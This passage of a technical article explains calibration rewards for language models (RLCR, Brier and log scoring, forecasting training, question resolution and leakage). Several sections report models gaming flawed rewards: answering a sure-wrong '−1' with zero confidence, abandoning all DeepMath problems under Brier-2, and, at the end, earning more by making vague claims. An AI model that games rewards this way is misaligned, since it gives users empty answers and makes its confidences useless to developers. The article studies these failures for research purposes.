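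### RLCR's accuracy and calibration

The main experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The MIT researchers prompted the model for reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They took 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the information needed. They left both of these paragraphs in for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

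The RLCR paper compares RLCR with training on a correctness-only reward. The comparison also includes a classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. In the HotpotQA results below, each test question came with both relevant paragraphs. Six other datasets covered trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
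|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.69 on that dataset, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model, so RLCR's confidences carry some information about which answers are right.

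An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, and it averages over errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, 91% of RLCR's answers were right and its ECE was 0.30, so its stated confidence must have been much too low. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, 12% were right and its ECE was 0.34, so its stated confidence must have been much too high. The correctness-only model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because its stated confidence is high everywhere and these questions happened to be easy.

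Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. On three mathematics test sets, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness-only reward. The classifier matched RLCR's ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On five other datasets RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the correctness-only model, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

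One variant had a short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR. Its ECE on those other datasets was 0.18, but its accuracy dropped to 43.8%. This model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* attributes most of this problem, which looks a lot like deliberate failure, to a formatting habit from mathematics training. Its evidence is that an extra line in the prompt telling the model not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

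The reward matters more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's. Asking the correctness-only model to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gain also depends on the model. RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 for a model from the OLMo-2 family and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

These confidences are about whether the checker will accept an answer, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, without the paragraphs that would settle it. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The checker marked this wrong because it required an exact match with the accepted answer, "Lithuanian-born French". This strict checker lowers the best confidence to report, while *Rewarding Doubt*'s lenient one could raise it.

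### Whether models exploit a faulty reward

A reward can favor answers that are certain to be wrong without the model learning to give them, because training may never discover that strategy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has evidence on both sides. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the Brier version of the reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With log loss at equal weight, it answered "−1" with 0% confidence nearly every time.

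But when the MIT researchers trained a log version on HotpotQA, it reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, and they saw no sign of the trick. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test questions included both useful paragraphs, so a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing would still have done well.

Tan and colleagues tested the question more widely. They write a reward scheme as a pair of functions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. These are the main schemes they compared:

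| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Can a sure error pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Brier score | −(1 − q)² | −q² | Yes |
| Log loss | ln q | ln(1 − q) | Yes |
| Brier-k | 1 − k(1 − q)² | −kq² | If k is above 1 |
| Log-k | 1 + k ln q | k ln(1 − q) | Yes, for small p |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | No |

Brier-1 is RLCR's reward, and Brier-2 doubles the penalty. The hybrid behaves like half of Brier-1 at low confidence and like log loss at high confidence. Two families of schemes, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fill the gaps between correctness-only and Brier-1 and between Brier-1 and the hybrid.

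Averaging Kalai and colleagues' exam rule over its threshold t gave a Brier penalty earlier. Any other non-negative weights on the thresholds also give a safe scheme, meaning one in which lowering the chance of being right never raises the expected reward. We can also add one fixed amount to the reward for right answers and another to the reward for wrong answers, as long as the first is at least as large as the second. Tan and colleagues prove the converse, that every safe scheme with smooth reward functions has this form. The hybrid gives every threshold the same weight, and Brier-1 gives threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). Log-k would need a weight of k/t, which adds up to infinity near t = 0.

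They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and two other small models on some of them. Their modified HotpotQA differs from RLCR's, since it removes two of each question's sources at random. Questions that lose a relevant source are harder. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training:

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
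|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Log-0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

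On modified HotpotQA, the results fit the derivation well. The Brier score alone, like log loss alone, reduced accuracy to almost zero. Brier-2 reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Log-1, which has a higher break-even point than Brier-2 (65% compared with 50%), reduced accuracy more. Brier-1's accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only reward throughout. Log-0.19, where k is 1/ln 202, makes a sure error advantageous only for reports below 1/203. The model could not report anything lower than 1/202, and accuracy held up.

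This explanation fits the other datasets less well. Brier-2 wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, even on problems the model would otherwise have solved half the time. Giving up on every problem is the best policy there only if the model can't tell which ones it is likely to solve. Yet Brier-2 did almost no harm on the hard BigMath problems, where the model trained only for correctness solves about a third. Tan and colleagues leave for later work the question of when models learn to give up.

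The hybrid's poor result on DeepMath needs a different explanation, because an answer certain to be wrong never earns a reward under that scheme. The cause may be that uncertain attempts earn very little. At a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under Brier-1 and 0.18 under Log-0.19. Noise in training may easily obscure such a weak incentive.

In medicine, a developer may prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Brier-2 in effect rewards a model for answering when its chance of being right is above 50% and for giving up when it is below. Tan and colleagues describe a general way to build such schemes by shifting the rewards of a safe one, so that the expected reward falls until the chance of being right reaches a chosen p and rises after it. For the Brier version, the break-even point is twice p, so a developer who wants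 the model to abstain below 50% has to set p at 25%. The DeepMath result suggests that such schemes are risky during training, since a model that stops attempting problems gets no practice at solving them.

### Rewards that favour caution

The safe schemes differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Brier-1 and the hybrid are both strictly proper, so a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by reporting 60%. Under Brier-1, reporting either 80% or 40% instead lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, reporting 80% lowers it by 0.077 and reporting 40% lowers it by 0.038.

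The expected reward is linear in p, so a forecaster that maximizes it and is torn equally between 50% and 70% still does best to say 60%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own chances will lean towards the mistake with the smaller penalty, but the difference in penalties can have this effect only because training is imperfect. It does seem to matter in their experiments, where models trained with schemes nearer the hybrid end were generally less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the output format.

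*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) discourages overconfidence in another way. The model states its confidence r that its reasoning is correct and its confidence q that its answer is correct. The reward is RLCR's reward minus a × (q − r)² if the answer is right, or minus b × r² if it is wrong, where a and b are adjustable weights. The aim is for the model to state high confidence only when it is confident in both its reasoning and its answer.

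These extra terms remove the guarantee that the model does best by stating its exact probability of being right. The reward penalizes reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong, so the best r is below the best q, and the penalty for a gap between them pulls q down too. If a and b were both 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to state 48% for its answer and 29% for its reasoning. Smaller weights would shift the numbers less. The best attainable reward still rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to answer correctly.

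Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems. These are the results on six mathematics benchmarks and six other datasets:

| Model and reward | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
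| Qwen3-8B, correctness-only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, correctness-only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by more than seven points, so its calibration term can reduce accuracy more than the original experiments suggest. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss and had lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison.

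Part of the improvement in ECE may come from the reward lowering confidence overall, since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. On the other datasets, AUROC was the same for RL-ARC and RLCR with both Qwen2.5 and Llama, so the stated confidences became better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B is better evidence for Lee and Lee's idea, because its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 elsewhere.

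### Several candidate answers

RLCR scores one answer at a time, but a model can give different answers when it tries the same question repeatedly. If only one can be right, their confidences should add up to at most 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the RLCR model's sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On less familiar datasets they exceeded 100%, but by less than the correctness-only model's sums did. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence still picked the right answer more often than a simple majority vote.

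A single-answer reward also gives the model no reason to mention its second choice. Suppose it thinks an actor is French with 40% probability and Italian with 30%. "French" earns 0.16 on average and "Italian" 0.09, so it should say only "French". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends the approach to several candidate answers. Tan and colleagues cite a much older paper on scoring lists, by Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in which forecasters offer several options with a probability for each and get a bonus if the right one is among them.

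The simplest way to score a list would be to give each candidate the RLCR reward separately. With honest confidences, the expected total is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.25 for "French" and "Italian" together. Adding a plausible candidate raises this total, and adding one that is certainly wrong, at 0% confidence, leaves it unchanged. But if the checker accepted both "French" and "a Frenchman", each would earn 0.16, so the model could get a higher reward by rewording its most likely answer than by naming the alternative. To prevent this, the checker has to recognize when two differently worded answers make the same claim.

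## Forecasting future events and deciding how questions resolve

A yes-or-no question about the future, such as "Will Atlético Madrid win on Saturday?", fixes the claim, so the model supplies only a probability and can't improve its score by giving an obviously wrong answer. The Brier score can therefore be the whole reward, without RLCR's added reward for correctness. On open-ended questions, such as who will become the next finance minister, the model has to give an answer as well as a probability, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). If the Brier score were the whole reward there, the model could improve its score by giving an obviously wrong answer.

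A probability also means something slightly different for a future event. When a model gives 70% to a trivia answer, the answer is already right or wrong, and a better-informed model could have given 100% or 0%. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic. A football match also involves aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if a forecaster had all the information available before kick-off and used it perfectly. If that forecaster gave a probability of 70%, the expected Brier loss would still be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

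The match also happens only once. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. Suppose that 70% is the right forecast for each of a series of independent events, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier loss is only 0.01 lower per event on average, and it is higher on every event that doesn't happen. The first forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 events.

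### Why single outcomes can spoil training

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) studied this problem with American football in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. At some point in a National Football League game, the model has to state the probability that the team with the ball will win. The betting market provides a strong independent estimate for comparison.

The obvious reward is the negative Brier loss, computed from the final result. In theory, it should produce calibrated forecasts, but Singh and colleagues found that it made calibration worse. They give two reasons.

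One difficulty is noise. If teams in a certain position win 60% of the time, each result is still 1 or 0, so every update moves the forecast towards 1 or 0. The updates balance out at 60%, but only over many games. Extra plays from the same game add less information than plays from different games, because they all share one result. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses a simulation to illustrate how hard it is to fit win probabilities to such noisy and highly correlated data, even without a language model.

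Singh and colleagues replaced the single result with a win rate r, estimated from past games that had reached a similar position. If the loss is (r − q)² and r is right on average, the expected loss is

(q − p)² + variance of r.

The best report is still p. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), or 0.24 at 60%, while the variance of a win rate r from 400 independent games is 0.24/400 = 0.0006. A program can compute r from old records, so nobody has to label anything.

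The drawback is that similar positions aren't identical. If r mixes strong teams with weak ones, the model learns a blend of the two. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the rate still contains some noise when it comes from a finite sample of similar positions.

The other reason is that policy-gradient training normally adjusts the probability of every token in an output, including the reasoning before the forecast, according to how well the whole output scored. If an unlikely team wins, the update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever argument led to a high forecast for that team, even if the argument was bad. In the football experiments, training on the final probability made the reasoning incoherent.

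A gradient mask multiplies the update for each reasoning token by zero, so the reward acts directly only on the final forecast's tokens. *Rewarding Doubt* protected its answers from direct updates in much the same way. The separation isn't perfect, since the same parameters produce the reasoning and the forecast, but with the mask the model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning. Singh and colleagues also tried direct prediction, in which the model writes no reasoning.

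With direct prediction, a seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. But the two models had the same Brier score, so the frontier model must have been somewhat better at telling likely winners from likely losers. A simple tabular estimator also had the same Brier score, which suggests the trained model had learned roughly what could be learned from a good table of past results. The market did slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others didn't have.

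### Training on questions from the news

Football has thousands of similar plays from which to calculate a success rate, but there is no such record for a question like whether the US government would announce, by the end of February 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. A developer who trains on such questions has to use single outcomes or a substitute such as the market price. The survey describes this choice as a trade of variance for bias, since a price is less noisy but includes the market's mistakes.

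The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* argues that the noise in single outcomes should average out, as it does in pretraining. A model that predicts the next word well is still penalized if the text has a typo there, but pretraining works because such accidents average out while the learning rate starts high and gradually falls.

The evidence from news questions mostly supports this view. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier loss as its reward. When the model gave no readable forecast, it received either the worst possible loss of 1 or a milder 0.25, the loss for saying 50%. The milder penalty gives the model little reason not to give a forecast, because an honest forecast never has an expected loss above 0.25. According to the survey, one model of this size matched the accuracy of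 larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The approach is now routine enough that Thinking Machines, an AI company, includes a recipe for it in its documentation. In the company's *Forecasting with RL*, 1,024 training questions are enough, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass through them.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares different proper scoring rules in the same set-up, which *Rewarding Doubt* did not do. It builds on the team's *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which the model sees only information from before a cutoff date and a separate resolver uses later evidence to settle the outcome. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about politics, business, sports and other news, and tested it on 965 more.

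Besides the Brier and log scores, they tried three other strictly proper rules. The spherical score divides the probability assigned to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The Beta(2,8) rule puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) rule on errors near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier loss | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
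| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier loss of 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that forecaster. The same report is optimal under all five scoring rules, but Beta(8,8) did clearly worse than the others. Its rewards hardly change far from 50%, where many of these forecasts belong, so the model gets little feedback there. The differences among the other four are small, and the main comparison has only one training run per rule. The log score's steep penalty for confident errors may have helped calibration a little, but the evidence is weak.

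Turtel and colleagues also modified GRPO, a popular training algorithm that samples several outputs for each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it makes the size of the update depend on which forecasts happened to be in the group.

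Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and half of the sampled forecasts say 60% and half say 70%. Under the Brier reward, a 70% forecast beats the group's average by 0.035 if the event happens and falls short by 0.065 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 0.035 − 0.4 × 0.065 = −0.005, so training correctly discourages it. After the division, the two differences become +1 and −1. The average advantage is now 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training encourages the exaggerated forecast, as it would with absolute error. This could be one reason training on single outcomes goes well in some experiments and badly in others.

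### Comparisons with people and markets

The agent in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* scored 71.0 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 70.9. These scores are on an index based on the Brier score and adjusted for difficulty. But the agent relies partly on a signal from human crowds, and it was the only method in the comparison that significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate where one existed.

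Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that claims of matching human forecasters can be circular, because a model that finds the market price can copy it. They recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, and even giving it past market prices openly. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) instead hides market prices during training, so a model can earn its reward of 1 − (Y − q)² only through research and prior knowledge.

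*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares agents with the market on 126 Polymarket questions. At confidence levels of 70% and above, one agent's accuracy followed the market's closely. Its training used a rubric that penalized unsupported changes of probability, so this result can't be attributed to a scoring rule alone. With so few questions, the comparison could also miss a sizeable difference between the agent and the market.

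### Writing questions that can resolve

Turtel and colleagues excluded every question whose outcome they couldn't settle unambiguously. Forecasting platforms try to prevent such cases by giving each question resolution criteria, which specify what has to happen, by when, and which source will be used to determine the outcome.

*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, gives the example of a pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression this year" and can claim success whatever happens. On a prediction market, the question would instead be whether anyone will be killed that year in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea.

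Decision analysts check such questions with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the past and future, but made no judgment calls, could say whether the event happened. The question about a death at sea comes fairly close to passing, though someone might still argue over what counts as a confrontation. "Increased aggression" fails because even a complete list of ship movements and threats doesn't settle how to weigh them.

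A question with clear criteria can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up measuring how quickly countries rolled out tests. The essay's author thinks that whoever resolves a question should follow its intent when the wording is ambiguous, but shouldn't use intent to override clear wording. The author also recommends choosing in advance who makes the final decision, though that decision is still a judgment.

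In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, other people disagreed, and after a long argument the market resolved to "No". The clairvoyant would know every detail of the outfit and still couldn't say whether it was a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, so forecasting well meant predicting how those voters would interpret the word "suit".

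### An automatic question generator

Writing good criteria takes people a lot of time, so Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system to do it. Language models that can search the web propose rough questions based on a news article or company report, and another model adds precise criteria to each question. Further models then rate whether the question is worthwhile, unambiguous, and resolvable by a program. A question had to get the top rating on all three to pass. The system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 starting texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

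The questions covered events between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

The abstract reports that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures are based on a random sample of 100 questions that one expert forecaster carefully resolved. The expert judged that 3 questions should have been annulled (cancelled without an answer) and found 4 errors in the automatic resolutions. Bosse and colleagues assumed that every rate was equally likely beforehand and estimated an annulment rate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9% and an error rate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 4.9%. Because the sample is small, the ranges are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments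 and 1.6% to 9.8% for errors.

The 96% is also a generous measure of clarity, because it counts a question as fine if the expert managed to resolve it. All three annulments happened because the necessary data weren't available. When other expert forecasters judged the wording of 149 questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and a further 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of about 4% with about 8% on Metaculus, a platform where people write the questions. The comparison is encouraging, but their questions all resolved within about three months, and questions that stay open longer have more time to become unresolvable.

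### What a wrong resolution does to the best forecast

Suppose the resolver reverses the true outcome in 5% of cases, at random. An event with a 99% chance then resolves to "Yes" with probability

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

The report with the best expected score is therefore 94.1%. In general, with an error rate e, the best report is e + (1 − 2e)p. This formula leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and moves all others towards 50%. With an error rate of 5%, no report should go above 95%, and the best reports for events with chances of 99% and 99.9% are less than one point apart.

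The penalty for ignoring these errors depends on the scoring rule. A model that keeps reporting 99% adds 0.0024 to its expected Brier loss and 0.057 to its expected log loss. Paleka and colleagues also show that, with a constant rate of wrong labels, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping its forecasts away from the extremes than by reporting true probabilities. If the error rate e is known and constant, a developer can undo the distortion by calculating (q − e)/(1 − 2e) from the model's report q.

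Only two of the four errors in the FutureSearch sample reversed a yes or no, so the errors don't all fit this simple model. The other two were questions that the resolver should have annulled. With a reversal rate of 2%, the best report for an event with a 99% probability would be 97.0%.

The errors also aren't entirely random. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no search results about additions and wrongly concluded that there had been none. Bosse and colleagues found that questions were especially hard to resolve when the evidence was in a searchable database or when nobody would have reported that something didn't happen. A model trained on such verdicts can learn to give obscure events lower probabilities than equally likely famous ones, and a single correction for the error rate wouldn't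 fix this.

### Leaks from the future

Developers can't wait months for each reward, so they usually train and test on events that have already happened and try to hide later information from the model. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer still leaks.

The selection of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer uses the question in 2025 because it has resolved. A model that knows it is 2025 can work out that the answer is "No", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of questions could appear only because the event had happened early. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a model that knew when they had resolved.

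Questions that a program writes from old news have a related weakness, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such clues to get more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

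Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to dates before October 2024, and found a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that month. Ranking can leak information even when every page has the right date. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because later events had influenced the ranking.

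To prevent leaks, *Do Your Own Research* blocks prediction-market sites, removes results and lines of text from after the cutoff, and has a language model check each remaining result. The agent that came close to the superforecasters had four layers of protection, but a later audit still found 1.5% leakage. Leaks are arguably worse in training than in testing, because a model rewarded for finding answers in misdated pages learns to be confident whenever it finds an answer, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

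Even without leaks, a good score may be weak evidence of general forecasting ability. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined came from one database of armed conflicts. Average Brier loss also gives most weight to questions near 50%. In their example, half the questions have a 50% chance of resolving yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions has an average loss of 0.125. A forecaster who answers 5% on every rare-event question but cuts the loss on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 has a lower average loss, about 0.10.

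The outcomes of different questions are often linked. A model that treated a Republican victory in the 2024 US election as certain would have made bold forecasts about hundreds of policies in 2025, and most of them would have scored better because that one assumption was right. Such overconfidence doesn't improve the Brier score on average, but a developer who tests many models and keeps the one with the best score may well pick one that was overconfident and lucky.

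### Claims that precise questions leave out

Some claims have a definite answer that no resolver can find. Bosse and colleagues mention a question about whether the EU or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable. The clairvoyant could answer it, but a program that finds no announcement can't determine whether none was made or its search missed one. Claims about what would have happened under a different policy are even harder to resolve, because nobody observes the outcome.

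Other claims can't be resolved as written because they depend on standards they don't state. Examples are "Sydney is expensive", "the minister handled the crisis badly" and "China has become more aggressive". A question writer can replace each with something measurable, as the South China Sea question does, but the replacement is a different claim. For example, deaths at sea could fall in a year when threats and blockades increased.

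Several precise questions, such as ones about Sydney's rents, wages and grocery prices, give more information than one. But even if a model forecast all the answers perfectly, two people who accepted every number could still disagree about whether the city is expensive.

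## One vague claim scored under several readings

People can score the claim "Sydney is expensive" even if they disagree about whether it's true, as long as someone supplies a verdict. A strictly proper rule then rewards a forecaster for predicting that verdict. The claim "The new drug works well," about a hypothetical drug, illustrates what the resulting number means.

A trial of the drug is about to finish. Different people would take the claim to mean that the drug lowers mortality, that it eases symptoms, or that the trial meets its main endpoint, the result the researchers chose in advance as its chief test. A forecaster puts the probabilities that these readings are true at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. Resolution criteria would normally fix one reading beforehand, but here the resolver chooses one afterwards.

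### The best report is a weighted average

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the chances that the resolver uses the mortality, symptom and endpoint readings. They add up to 1. If the choice of reading doesn't depend on how the trial turns out, the resolver marks the claim true with probability

m = 0.2w₁ + 0.9w₂ + 0.6w₃.

The forecaster can treat a verdict of "true" as an ordinary event with probability m, so reporting m gives the best expected score under both the Brier and log rules.

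| Resolver | Weight on mortality | Weight on symptoms | Weight on endpoint | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to use each reading | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 57% |
| Thinks mostly of survival | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 35% |
| Thinks mostly of comfort | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 77% |

The forecaster's beliefs about the drug are the same in every row. Over many claims like this one, the survival-minded resolver would mark 35% true and the comfort-minded resolver would mark 77% true, so a calibrated model would assign 35% under the first and 77% under the second. If a developer trained a model with the first resolver and tested it with the second, its expected Brier loss would be 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%.

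The scoring rule works correctly in all these cases. It elicits the probability that a particular resolver will mark the claim true, which combines a forecast about the drug with a forecast of how that person will interpret the claim.

The weighted average also depends on the resolver choosing a reading without regard to the results. A generous resolver might accept the claim if any of the readings came true. If the three outcomes are independent, the best report is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 97%, higher than the probability of any single reading. If the resolver instead required all three to come true, the best report would be 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 11%.

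### Claims that are partly true

Instead of choosing a reading, the resolver could give partial credit. Under fractional resolution, the outcome is a number a between 0 and 1. Suppose each reading counts for a third. If the drug eases symptoms and meets the endpoint but doesn't lower mortality, then a = 2/3. The Brier loss becomes (a − q)², and its expected value is

(q − A)² + variance of a,

where A is the value of a that the forecaster expects on average. The log loss becomes −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q), which mixes the losses for "true" and "false" in the proportions a and 1 − a. Taking the expectation replaces a with A, so the minimum is at q = A. The same mixture works for the spherical score, or any other strictly proper rule. These rules all stay proper, but the best report is now the expected degree of truth.

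With equal weights, A is 0.57, the same as the best report when the resolver picks one reading at random. Fractional resolution lowers the variance of the outcome from 0.25 to 0.05 if the three results are independent, so a model could learn the same report from fewer examples, as with the win rates in the football experiments.

This assumes that the resolver computes the degree of truth, a, with a known formula. If people judge it instead, the forecaster has to predict their habits as well as the trial's outcome. Judges who dislike fractions, for example, might round two thirds up to "true".

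Fractional resolution also gives a report of 50% two possible meanings. Suppose "drug A works well" could mean that the drug eases symptoms or that it lowers mortality, and the resolver counts the two readings equally. If everyone knows that drug A eases symptoms but doesn't lower mortality, the claim is certain to resolve as half true, and the best report is 50%. The best report is also 50% for the precise claim that drug B lowers mortality, if the forecaster thinks it has an even chance of being true. The result of a mortality trial would move the forecast for drug B to 0% or 100%, but no evidence would move the one for drug A. Someone who sees only "50%" can't tell these situations apart, though the difference might well affect which drug a patient chooses. Reporting a separate probability for each reading would show the difference.

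The Brier and log scores also differ in how they compare the two drugs. The correct report has a Brier loss of 0 for drug A and an expected Brier loss of 0.25 for drug B, while the log loss is 0.69 for both. This difference doesn't affect the best report about a given claim, but it matters when a model chooses which claims to make.

### When looseness pays

Under the correctness-minus-Brier reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, an honest report of probability p earns p² on average. The claim that the trial will meet its main endpoint earns 0.6² = 0.36. If the model instead writes "The drug shows promise for some patients", and the resolver marks such claims true 95% of the time, it earns 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The model is calibrated in both cases, but it gets two and a half times the reward for telling the reader less. Removing the correctness term doesn't fix this, because the vague claim still has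 a lower expected Brier loss, about 0.05 compared with 0.24.

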